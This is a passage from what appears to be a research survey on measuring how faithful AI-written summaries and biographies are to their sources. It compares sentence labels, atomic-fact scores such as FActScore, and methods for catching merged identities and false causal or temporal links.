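About one accepted sentence in twenty therefore seems to contain an error, but this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only ten cases per dataset. The intervals reflect only the small number of cases. The estimate also leaves out every error that at least one of the five judges missed, so the true share could be higher. Of the 20 reviewed sentences, 11 were not confirmed as errors, so even a unanimous verdict from five judges is not enough to overturn a human label.

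Eight of the nine confirmed cases look like small slips:

| Type of error | What the summary says | What the source says |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The resolution is number 20-0386. | It is number 21-0386. |
| Misread figure | Sales-tax collection rose by 40%. | Collection stands at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier. |
| Added attribute | A disorder called PLS is rare and autosomal recessive. | It is autosomal recessive. |
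| Added inference | There may be a battle over who owns a catalog. | Someone asks what will happen to the catalog. |
| Dropped condition | Certain concentrations apply in general. | They apply to two named laboratory systems. |
| Reversed condition | The United States may take military action whatever the outcome of meetings. | There will be one more attempt to restore inspections first. |
| Proposal stated as fact | A city will provide a 10.4-acre parcel for housing. | There is a recommendation to approve a term sheet. |
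| Overstatement | A resolution passed unanimously. | "The ayes have it." |

Most of these sentences are about the right subject and get most of the details right. An annotator who looks for the topic in the source will find it, and may not notice that the sentence has turned a recommendation into a decision or a majority into unanimity. The consequences of these errors vary. The disorder may well be rare, and calling it so would mislead few people, but the wrong resolution number would send a reader to the wrong document. The sentence about military action misstates a government's position.

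The ninth case, a sentence in MSumBench, mentions mass spectrometry, neuropeptides and three named organs, none of which appear in the source. Because most of the sentence is unsupported, neither averaging nor a single overlooked word explains why people accepted it.

Annotators do count subtle errors as errors when they notice them. Tang and colleagues sorted the errors their linguists found into types, including opinions stated as facts and changes of tense or modality. In one example of the second type, a summary says that a judge "has allowed" students who did not pass to potentially graduate, while the source says the ruling could allow it. Some newer instructions name such changes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to count it as an unsupported claim if an answer drops a qualifier or changes "may" to "will" or "most" to "all".

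Errors remained in TofuEval partly because of how Tang and colleagues checked their labels. The linguists wrote an explanation only when they rejected a sentence, and Tang and colleagues used these explanations to find and remove mistaken rejections. Wrongly accepted sentences had no explanations, so this review could not catch them. LLM judges can miss part of a sentence too. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled a sentence "full support" because it overlooked information near the end.

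### Three ways to label a mixed sentence

Even an annotator who spots the error has to decide how to label the sentence. In the invented council summary, three of the four facts in the second sentence are supported. The sentence is unfaithful under a strict rule, partially supported on a three-level scale, and faithful if the label follows the majority of its content. If these labels count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the same sentence can receive any of the three scores, depending on the rule.

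The strict label follows from the definition of faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Liang used it to audit four AI search engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences. Min and colleagues object that a strict label hides differences in quality, but an evaluator can recover that detail by asking annotators what is wrong, as Tang and colleagues did. The greater difficulty is that a strict label is correct only if the annotator has checked every part of the sentence.

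Thakur and colleagues used the label "partially supported" for sentences that the cited passage supports only in part, and scored it 0.5. The human judges who had not seen GPT-4o's labels gave it to 25% of 6,742 sentences, while GPT-4o gave it to 36%. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones for only 56% of the sentences, and the published counts imply that in 83% of the disagreements, one of the two had chosen "partially supported". This gives some support to Min and colleagues' worry about subjectivity and low agreement.

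Other studies found higher agreement. Liu, Zhang and Liang used the same three levels for single citations, and pairs of their annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgment. Disagreements may also be small. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three people labelled 105 claims on a four-level scale from "supported" to "contradicted". One was stricter than the others about what counted as fully supported, but 97% to 98% of the labels from any two people were at most one level apart. *SimInter* also reports that 94% of its claims had support, which weakens this evidence, because labels that are mostly at one end of a scale will rarely be far apart. In the results from Thakur and colleagues, where the labels were more evenly spread, the human and GPT-4o chose opposite ends of the scale for about 7% of sentences, compared with about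 23% expected by chance.

Kamoi and colleagues avoid much of the subjectivity by deriving a claim's label from the labels of its subclaims. This requires splitting the claim first, which gives up the main convenience of sentence labels. The label also still covers too wide a range, since a sentence with one of its five facts supported gets the same 0.5 as a sentence with four supported.

When the source is a short citation or quotation, "partially supported" can also mean that the evidence is incomplete rather than that the statement is wrong. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with exact quotations from reference material. For Claude Opus 5, the quotations fully supported 37.1% of claims. An LLM judge then looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had read, and the share rose to 85.1%. Many partially supported claims were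 therefore faithful to the material, but the model had not quoted enough of it. A strict label based on the quotations alone would not have distinguished these claims from wrong ones.

Labelling by majority usually happens by accident, when an annotator forms a general impression of a sentence, but it can also be part of the instructions. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge whose prompt defines "fully supported" as having most of the information supported. This rule avoids failing a good sentence over trivial objections to its wording, and it may be adequate for checking that a citation is relevant. As a test of faithfulness, however, it misses the errors in the table above, because nearly all those sentences are mostly right. It would also pass the council summary's "approved". An evaluator who wants to tolerate loose wording can tell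 annotators to accept paraphrases that keep the meaning, while still requiring support for every fact.

Readers also need to know how a study merges its labels. LLM-AggreFact counts partially supported claims as negative, while *SimInter* counts them as positive when it reduces its four levels to two. The safest approach is to collect the finer labels and publish them alongside any merged version, so that readers can merge them differently. *VeriTrail* (2025) followed the first part of this approach by having annotators choose from more detailed options, which it later reduced to "fully supported" and "not fully supported".

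## What counts as one atomic fact

The atomic fact developed from the *summary content unit*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 as part of the Pyramid Method for evaluating summaries. Several people summarize the same source, and annotators look for pieces of content that recur across the summaries in different words. Each piece is a unit, and its weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. A machine-written summary scores well if it includes many high-weight units.

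Min and colleagues likened their atomic facts to these units when they built FActScore in 2023, but they dropped the older method's weights, so every fact counts equally. They also dropped the comparison between summaries, which had helped to set the size of a unit because annotators could leave two details together if no summary separated them. Atomic facts come from a single text, so nothing comparable sets their size.

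### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people and scored them in five steps:

1. Simple rules remove responses in which the model declines to answer.
2. Software splits each biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence into atomic facts.
3. A person revises the list by splitting or merging facts.
4. A second person labels each fact. Facts that have nothing to do with the request are "irrelevant", and the others are "supported" or "not supported", depending on Wikipedia.
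5. The score is the share of facts with the label "supported".

Let A be the list of atomic facts in a response y, |A| the number of facts in it, and C the knowledge source. Then:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. This applies the averaging rule to atomic facts, with Wikipedia as C instead of a source document.

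Besides giving every fact equal weight, Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, and that the pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap. The formula also depends on A being the right list. People who revised InstructGPT's lists split its facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they found its facts too fine nearly twice as often as too coarse. The automated version of FActScore uses the model's list without revision, which Min and colleagues considered close enough to the human one.

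Some facts depend on others, which complicates the count. A sentence in one biography states that Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows. It yields eight facts. Wikipedia supports four of them but not her appearances in the second and third shows. The last two facts state only that these are television shows, and the annotators labelled them "irrelevant" because they elaborate on unsupported facts. The sentence scores 50% if the irrelevant facts count (4 of 8) and 67% if they do not (4 of 6).

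The published totals imply that irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to about 65%, and the search engine PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to about 85%. PerplexityAI's score would rise more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

### No settled size

The studies described so far average between 2.2 and 5.0 facts per sentence, but their texts differ, so this range is weak evidence that the count depends on the method. Splitting the same texts in different ways is a better test. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 facts per biography and another found 32.9. It gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be counted as one fact or three.

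If a text has one unsupported fact among n, its score is 1 − 1/n, so a longer list gives a higher score. The invented council summary, whose only error is the word "approved", could score any of the following:

| Way of dividing the summary | Facts | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per clause | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The seven facts listed earlier | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| The seven facts and three trivial ones, such as "A vote took place" | 10 | 9 | 90% |

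All three divisions have counterparts in real systems. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammatical test in which a claim is not atomic if it contains, for example, two joined clauses that each have a subject. The council's second sentence is a single clause, so it would pass as one claim, and the score would be no finer than a sentence-level score.

At the other extreme, trivial facts are common. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows several ways of splitting a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List*, which produce six, seven or eight facts depending on the method. One is that *Schindler's List* is a film, and another is that the mid-1990s are the years around 1995. Such facts are almost always supported, so they raise the score without testing anything the writer might have got wrong.

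People and language models can disagree about what counts as one atomic fact even when they have detailed guidelines. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), Schmidt, Keim and Dennig wrote guidelines on pronouns, conditions and conjunctions for German administrative documents, and revised them several times. Two people then listed the facts in the same three documents, and seven language models worked from the same guidelines. Agreement on the lists still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. Annotators differed over how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every fact it applies to. The models sometimes merged separate facts or left conditions out.

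Three documents are a very small sample, and Schmidt and colleagues measured agreement in a way that makes disagreement look larger than it is. They paired each fact in one list with at most one fact in the other. Suppose one person lists the seven council facts, and another merges the first with the second and the fifth with the sixth. The lists contain the same information, but at most five pairs can match, so agreement cannot exceed 5/7, or 71%.

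Tran and colleagues rejected one-to-one matching for this reason and instead compared each fact with its closest counterpart. On 100 Wikipedia sentences, the similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's facts and the reference facts was 0.87 by their method and 0.57 with one-to-one matching. Much of the disagreement between lists may therefore come from how the text is split rather than from its content. Differences in splitting still affect an averaged score, because the average depends on the number of facts.

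### Triples, whole claims and qualifiers

Some evaluators replace free sentences with a fixed structure. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compare three structures using a sentence that gives France's population, as of 2026, as 64.5 million excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an earlier system, uses *triples* of subject, relation and object. VeriScore, another, extracts whole claims that keep their modifiers. TriQua records a base triple and attaches *qualifiers* to it, such as a date or an exclusion. The last column below shows what happens if the year is wrong and everything else is right:

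| System | Units for the sentence | Score with a wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three triples: the population is 64.5 million; this figure dates from 2026; it excludes overseas departments | 2 of 3 |
| VeriScore | One claim containing all the details | 0 of 1 |
| TriQua | One base triple, one qualifier for the date and one for the exclusion | 2 of 3 |

RefChecker's first triple omits the date and the exclusion, so a judge might reject it after finding a figure for another year or for the whole of France. VeriScore keeps this context but fails the whole claim if one detail is wrong. In TriQua, the judge reads the base triple with its qualifiers and marks the parts that are wrong. The score is the share of parts that are supported after duplicates are removed.

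Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested the systems on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. They compared each system's scores with the human ones, using five different language models to run the systems:

| System | Correlation with human scores | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 8.47–10.06 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 8.73–8.95 |
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 7.85–8.45 |

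TriQua had the smallest mean error with every model, but its lead over the second-best system was only 0.3 to 0.9 points. RefChecker ranked the biographies better with three of the five models. The differences are small compared with the error all three systems share, about eight points or more per biography.

The test also favours small units, because the human scores are based on FActScore's atomic facts. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored each base triple with its qualifiers as a single claim, TriQua's error rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, which is more than its lead over VeriScore with any model. This increase does not show that larger units measure faithfulness less well, because they were compared with scores based on smaller units.

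### Rewriting facts so that they stand alone

Splitting a sentence can produce a fact that nobody can check. For example, "The site covers ten acres" is unclear if the source describes two sites. *Decontextualization* solves this by rewriting the fact to make sense without the surrounding text. Replacing a pronoun with a name is often enough, but a longer description may add a claim from elsewhere in the text.

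In the council summary, a model might rewrite the last three facts of the second sentence as follows:

- The vote on the site the council approved was six to three.
- The site the council approved covers ten acres.
- The site the council approved is for housing.

The council only recommended the site, so a judge who reads these statements literally will reject all three, as well as the original "The council approved a site". Four of the seven facts now fail, and the score drops from 86% to 43%, although the summary is unchanged and still contains one error. In general, if one error makes d of the n facts fail, the score is 1 − d/n.

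Wanner and colleagues found this kind of error in a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The fact "He began his wrestling career" was true, but the rewritten version added another wrestler's name as an alias, and the automatic checker rejected it.

Across their whole dataset, however, rewriting usually had the opposite effect. They took biographies by twelve language models and changed only how they split, rewrote and checked the facts:

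| Preparation of the facts | Facts per biography | Score when the checker sees only the fact | Score when it also sees context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewritten | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewritten, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Split and rewritten in one step | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The same biographies score from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the facts are extracted. This 28.5-point gap is almost as large as the 29-point gap between the best and worst of the three models in the original FActScore study. Rewriting the facts affected the score more than the number of facts did. Without rewriting, the one-step method's facts scored 35.9%, close to the 33.0% for the longer list.

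Scores rose because the checker often rejected true facts that lacked a name. It judged "She has appeared in several television series" false, but accepted the statement once "Susan Sarandon" replaced "She". With the one-step method, rewriting turned 16.3% of judgments from false to true and 3.3% from true to false. Some of the changes to false were corrections. For example, the checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the rewritten version, which named the writer and the university.

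These results come from a small 2023 model, and a stronger judge might handle bare pronouns better. Wanner and colleagues also compared the methods only with one another, so their averages do not show which score is closest to what a careful person would give.

### Limiting what rewriting adds

Gunjal and Durrett propose two requirements for a good fact. *Decontextuality* means that it identifies the right people, things and events on its own. *Minimality* means that it adds as little as possible to achieve this. They define minimality using E(m), the set of documents that fully support a rewritten fact m. Among the versions that are clear enough, the best has the largest E(m). "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth and club, because fewer documents give those details.

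A faithfulness checker has only one source, so E(m) contains either one document or none. The source supports "The site the council voted on covers ten acres" but not "The site the council approved covers ten acres." The definition selects the first version, which keeps the error in the one fact about approval. But Gunjal and Durrett's prompts ask a model to rewrite facts without showing it the evidence, so the model may still choose the second.

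They also measured how often ordinary rewriting adds too much. They rewrote facts from ChatGPT's answers using two prompts, one permissive and one restrictive, and looked for rewrites that had added a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a statement about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". A model then wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but left out that the album was a compilation. If a checker accepted the original fact but rejected the rewritten one, the added information had caused the rejection.

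Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and excluded necessary additions, such as "In the US" in a statement about a tax deadline. Unnecessary additions affected 9.6% of facts with the permissive prompt and 1.7% with the restrictive prompt. In a text of 30 facts, that is an average of about three facts with the permissive prompt and half a fact with the restrictive one.

Adding too little context to a fact also causes errors. The checker was right about 68.7% of 726 bare facts from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. Its accuracy rose to 73.4% with the restrictive prompt, 76.2% with the permissive one and 74.7% with Gunjal and Durrett's method. When they read 25 rewrites by each method, they judged 52% of their own to be both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for the restrictive prompt and 16% for the permissive one. Shared names are less of a problem when the evaluator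 already has the right source, so restrictive rewriting is usually enough for faithfulness checking. Sources that describe two sites, two drugs or two groups of patients need more care.

Wanner and colleagues' method, DnDScore, keeps the fact short and gives the judge the longer version as context, with an instruction to check only the short one. For the council summary, the judge would check "The site covers ten acres" and use "the site the council approved" only to identify the site. If the judge follows the instruction, the score returns to 86%. The method gave the right answer in the wrestler's case.

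Overall, adding context changed 16.5% of judgments from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. The context may have resolved unclear facts, or it may have made the judge more lenient, and only human labels could distinguish the two explanations.

Some sentences have several plausible readings even in context. Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies these sentences, which avoids checking a guess about what they mean. In tests against other methods, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, and it was the least likely to omit context that affected the verdict. It would not help with the council summary, where the sentence is clear but partly wrong.

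### When splitting changes the meaning

A fact can also lose part of its meaning when a model splits a sentence. Tran and colleagues give three examples from a decomposer that used FActScore's instructions:

- A sentence about climate mentions "1,000 years", but the number is missing from the resulting facts.
- A sentence reports that people "said they thought" something, and the fact states that they thought it.
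- A sentence attributes a claim about photographs of the 1918 flu pandemic to a Facebook post, and the two resulting facts weaken the attribution.

The first kind of change can hide an error, because nobody will check a number that has been removed. The other two can create an error, because a summary that accurately reports what people said would be judged on a claim about what they believed, or on whether the photographs are genuine.

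How often splitting loses details depends on the text. Tran and colleagues had four models split 1,000 news sentences into atomic facts, then measured the share of names, dates and figures that appeared in at least one fact. The averages ranged from 82% to 95%, compared with at least 99% for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They counted only exact matches, so some of the missing details may have been reworded rather than lost.

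Adding automatic checks and a second attempt at splitting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on the news sentences from 84% to almost 100%. But the second attempt sometimes rejoined facts that the first had separated. In one case, the first list gave the number of volunteers in a vaccine trial and the reduction in symptoms as separate facts. The repaired list combined them, so they would again share one label even if only one was wrong.

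Extracted facts are less likely to follow from the text when the subject matter is difficult. Two LLM judges found that over 99% of the facts that RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua extracted from ChatGPT's biographies followed from the text. For 200 GPT-4 answers to questions from fields such as business and virology, the share was 91% to 93% for RefChecker's triples, 96% to 97% for VeriScore's claims and 98% to 99% for TriQua's facts. Abstract statements fit badly into a subject, a relation and an object, and adding qualifiers seems to help.

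Good current pipelines make few such mistakes. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split medical conclusions into atomic facts with GPT-5.1, rewrote the facts to stand alone, filled in missing comparisons and conditions, and removed duplicates. Two doctors reviewed 469 facts from 200 sentences and judged 96.4% faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% complete.

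Even this error rate matters when the text is very accurate. If a model gets 97% of its facts right, the 3.6% of facts that splitting distorts may outnumber the 3% the model gets wrong. Jung and colleagues also discard facts that do not help to answer the question. This suits their purpose, but it would be a mistake in a faithfulness check, because an irrelevant statement can be unfaithful too.

### Comparing scores between studies

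Two averaged scores are comparable only if both used the same model and instructions to split the text into facts, the same policy on rewriting those facts, and the same context for the judge. The description "atomic facts checked by an LLM judge" is too vague to establish this, since it fits both the 33.0% and the 61.5% in the results from Wanner and colleagues. Researchers who want to compare their scores with older ones can run both procedures on the same sample of texts and see how far the results differ.

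Scores being compared also need to treat repeated and dependent facts the same way. When Wanner and colleagues obtained facts by splitting alone, removing duplicates eliminated nearly half of them but lowered the score by less than a point. When rewriting came before splitting, removing duplicates lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%, because the rewriting had repeated the same well-supported background in sentence after sentence. Counting or excluding dependent and off-topic facts can matter more, since PerplexityAI's score is 71.5% or 85% depending on that choice.

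Models are easier to compare when one study tests them all with the same procedure, because the procedure's quirks affect every model, though not always equally. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and Alpaca 7B, a small model, wrote 17. If both had the same percentage of supported facts, GPT-4's biographies would contain about three and a half times as many errors.

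Strict scores do not depend on the size of the facts, but they are more sensitive to distorted ones. If splitting distorts 3.6% of facts at random, about two thirds of texts with 30 facts will contain at least one distorted fact (1 − 0.964³⁰). Not every distortion changes a label, but one that does is enough to fail a faithful text. Before reporting a strict score, an evaluator should therefore compare each rejected fact with the sentence it came from.

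## Errors that checking facts one by one misses

A text can mislead even when it is accurately split into facts and the source supports every one. The error then lies in how the text combines them. The text may merge two people who share a name, put events in the wrong order, invent a cause, or turn "despite the objections" into "because of the objections".

Suppose the council summary had a fourth sentence:

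> Because residents asked about parking, the decision was put off to June.

The source mentions the question about parking and gives June as the date of the final decision, but it does not connect them. "Put off" is doubtful too, since the source mentions no earlier date, but suppose the judge accepts it as a loose way of saying "due in June". Whether the score reflects the invented cause then depends on how the evaluator divides the sentence:

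| Way of dividing the sentence | Unit that contains the cause | Score of the whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts: residents asked about parking; the decision was put off to June | None | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| The same two facts, and a third stating that one caused the other | The third fact | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| A base triple for the June date and a qualifier for the cause, as in TriQua | The qualifier | 7 of 9 (78%) |
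| One claim with all its modifiers, as in VeriScore | The whole claim | 6 of 8 (75%) |

These scores count the repeated fact about parking once. The summary scores 86% without the fourth sentence, so adding a false statement raises its score under the first division.

The strict rule does not help here. If the summary also said "recommended" instead of "approved", all eight facts in the first division would have support, so the strict score would be 1 by atomic fact but 0 by sentence. Strict scores are the same for every unit size only if the facts together contain everything the text says, and nothing guarantees this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that ensures splitting a claim preserves its truth.

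### Two people with one name

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) studied biographies that merge several people into one. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. Each name belonged to an average of 4.6 people. For each name, search software retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and a language model wrote a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model could often tell the people apart.

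Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to the swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The model's paragraph describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, has four steps:

1. A model splits the text into atomic facts.
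2. The evaluator puts two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same person.
3. The evaluator matches each group with the Wikipedia page that fits it best.
4. The evaluator checks every fact in the group against that page alone.

If the text has |A| facts in N groups, and kᵢ is the number of facts in group i that its page supports, then:

D-FActScore = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / |A|

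A biography of John Hemming that mixes facts about three men scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. A paragraph that separately introduces two men called Joseph F. Smith scores 87% on both, because D-FActScore does not penalize a text for covering several people if it keeps them distinct.

Three hired annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
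|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart.

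They also automated the method, using GPT-3.5 to group the facts. The automated version kept the three models in the same order, but the gap was only 8.9 points for Llama and 2.4 for ChatGPT, so it missed much of what the annotators found. The paper's abstract says that four open models score more than 10% lower on D-FActScore, but in the published results only Llama 2 13B has a gap of more than ten points.

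These models date from 2023, and Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause confusion, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often current models merge different people into one. But the flaw in FActScore does not depend on the model, and it affects faithfulness checking whenever a source describes two patients or two companies with similar names. D-FActScore corrects the labels but still averages them into one score.

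Rewriting the facts to stand alone can expose some cases where a text merges different people. If the biography calls Hanley a swimmer, the rewritten fact "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" will fail the check. The judge must also use the right evidence. In their test on people who share a name, Gunjal and Durrett counted a verdict as correct only if the supporting document was about the right person.

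### True events in the wrong order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested evaluators on stories whose events are all true but happen in the wrong order. They built their benchmark, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in order, software shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new story in which the events happen in the shuffled order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a break-up and the woman's outing with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

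The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives a degree of 10%. The four difficulty levels run from 80–90% (easiest) to 5–15% (hardest). Human reviewers checked 200 of the shuffled stories and found that shuffling had changed the meaning of at least 96% at each level and had kept the events intact in at least 98%.

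The next table gives each evaluator's AUC for telling correct summaries from shuffled ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Unit of judgment | Average AUC | AUC at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| SummaC (trained version) | Sentence | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic fact | 50.5% | 49.7% |
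| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic fact, plus the order of events | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, and a stronger model would probably not change this, because a judge given one event at a time has no information about the order. GPT-4o-mini also did poorly when given the whole text, but there it had the necessary information, so a better model could improve on its result. Among the Qwen3 models in the same test, the AUC rose from 50.9% for the smallest to 63.5% for the largest.

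DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, separates events from descriptive facts such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks every fact, then compares the order of the supported events in the source and in the text. Let S_E and S_D be the shares of events and of descriptive facts with support, S_O be 1 minus the degree of shuffling, and α be the share of all facts that are events. Then:

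DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Suppose six of ten facts are events, every fact has support, and 20% of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. The score is then 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, while FActScore would be 1.

DoveScore beats the best sentence method by 8.6 points, but it beats asking the same model about the whole text by only one point, and at the hardest level it does slightly worse. Checking the order makes up for what splitting loses but adds little more. A language model wrote all the shuffled stories, so the benchmark does not measure how often summarizers make such mistakes unprompted.

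### False links in ordinary summaries

Summaries made entirely of copied text give some idea of how often the links between facts are wrong, because any error must come from how the pieces were selected or combined. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 such summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

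That figure includes many texts that are only unclear, such as those that begin with "he" or "but" without making clear what the word refers to. Only two of the five categories cover summaries that the source doesn't support. In 3.9% of summaries, a word such as "that" referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1%, a passage was falsely connected to the one next to it. At most 5% of the summaries were therefore unfaithful in the strict sense.

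One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but do leave their trash, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect waste there. A system's summary left out the sentences about trash, so it gives the climbers' failure as the reason for the clean-up. Each sentence in the summary is copied from the article, so a list of its atomic facts would probably contain no error.

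Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, used a parser to map how phrases connect in 293 long summaries that models had written in their own words. The parser could not cleanly separate 14% of the sentences with link errors from their neighbours, compared with 8% of sentences without errors. This fits the idea that some false links cross sentence boundaries, though most sentences with link errors did not have this structure.

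Zhong and Litman use the map to adjust each sentence's score before combining them. This gives more weight to sentences where errors are more likely, but it doesn't check the links themselves. *InFi-Check* (2026) targets the links more directly by constructing examples of false ones. To make these, a model attributes the actions of two subjects to one, or reverses the direction of a causal or temporal relation.

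### The case for a larger unit

These results support judging larger units. If a judge never sees how two facts are connected, labeling both facts accurately cannot reveal that the connection is false. For errors in how facts are combined, a label for the sentence or whole text is therefore a more valid measure than a list of facts, though it locates the error less precisely.

Judging whole sentences catches only some of these errors. It can catch an unsupported causal claim made in one sentence, such as "Because residents asked about parking, the decision was put off to June". But the summary could make the same claim in two sentences: "Residents asked about parking. As a result, the decision was put off to June." A judge who sees only the second sentence cannot tell what "as a result" refers to. Similarly, "Hanley was born in 1936" and "He died in 1970" can each pass when checked separately,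 even if the pages that support them are about different men.

How much of the summary a judge can see matters as much as whether the judge labels sentences or atomic facts. TofuEval's linguists saw the whole summary, so they could have caught a false link to an earlier sentence, but they would still need instructions on which sentence to reject.

A whole-text label covers links of both kinds, but only if the reader notices them. GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the reordered events. Human annotators also disagreed in the study of copied summaries. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator called misleading, both called only 79 misleading, even after each had reconsidered the cases the other had flagged. Some of these disagreements were about judgment rather than attention, since the category covered bias and wrong impressions.

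Links that a text only implies are harder to judge, whatever the size of the unit being checked. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about John, Marilyn, a fight and a break-up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence would be misleading but literally compatible with the facts. It would pass under a definition of faithfulness that covers only what a text states. Annotators need to know whether to reject such a sentence, even when they check larger units.

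### Listing relations as further facts

The main argument against larger units is that an evaluator can keep small units and add the relations between them to the list. Several systems do this. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a model returns the atomic claims, a formula that connects them, and a list of causal links.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, turn each relation between a verb or event and its details into a short question and answer. One news summary said a man had died of measles, while the source said tests had confirmed measles but not the cause of death. Their method separates "Who died? A man", which the source supports, from "How someone died? From measles", which it does not. FActScore's list of facts combined both in "The man died of measles".

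The finer list needed 12 judgments instead of five and raised the score from 20% to 58%. The software that writes the questions works on one sentence at a time, so it would find the "because" in the council's fourth sentence but could miss a link between sentences.

When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger counted each of their qualifiers separately, 3,565 facts in ChatGPT's biographies became 5,622 units. In longer answers by GPT-4, 10,032 facts became 15,216 units. These are increases of 50% to 60%, and many of the qualifiers were times or places rather than links between facts. Checking the qualifiers takes no extra model calls, because the judge checks each one along with its base triple.

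Looking for every possible relation takes the evaluator much more work. A text with n facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for the eight council facts and 435 for a text of 30. Zheng and colleagues avoid comparing every pair by having a model sort all the events at once, which they acknowledge may be less accurate.

More units also create more opportunities for mistakes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split short sentences so finely that a purpose became a separate fact. "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" produced eight facts, one of them invalid. Six models then compared 1,000 such sentences with image captions. Every model was 2.3 to 8.5 points less accurate when its answer combined the labels of the small facts than when it judged the whole sentence.

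Relations can also be hard to judge even when they are on the list. In tests for *DiscoTrack* (2025), a benchmark on how passages connect, a model labelled 222 causal relations as explanations. It correctly identified that "because" fitted, but did not distinguish a cause ("Kim fell because Mary pushed her") from a reason for believing something.

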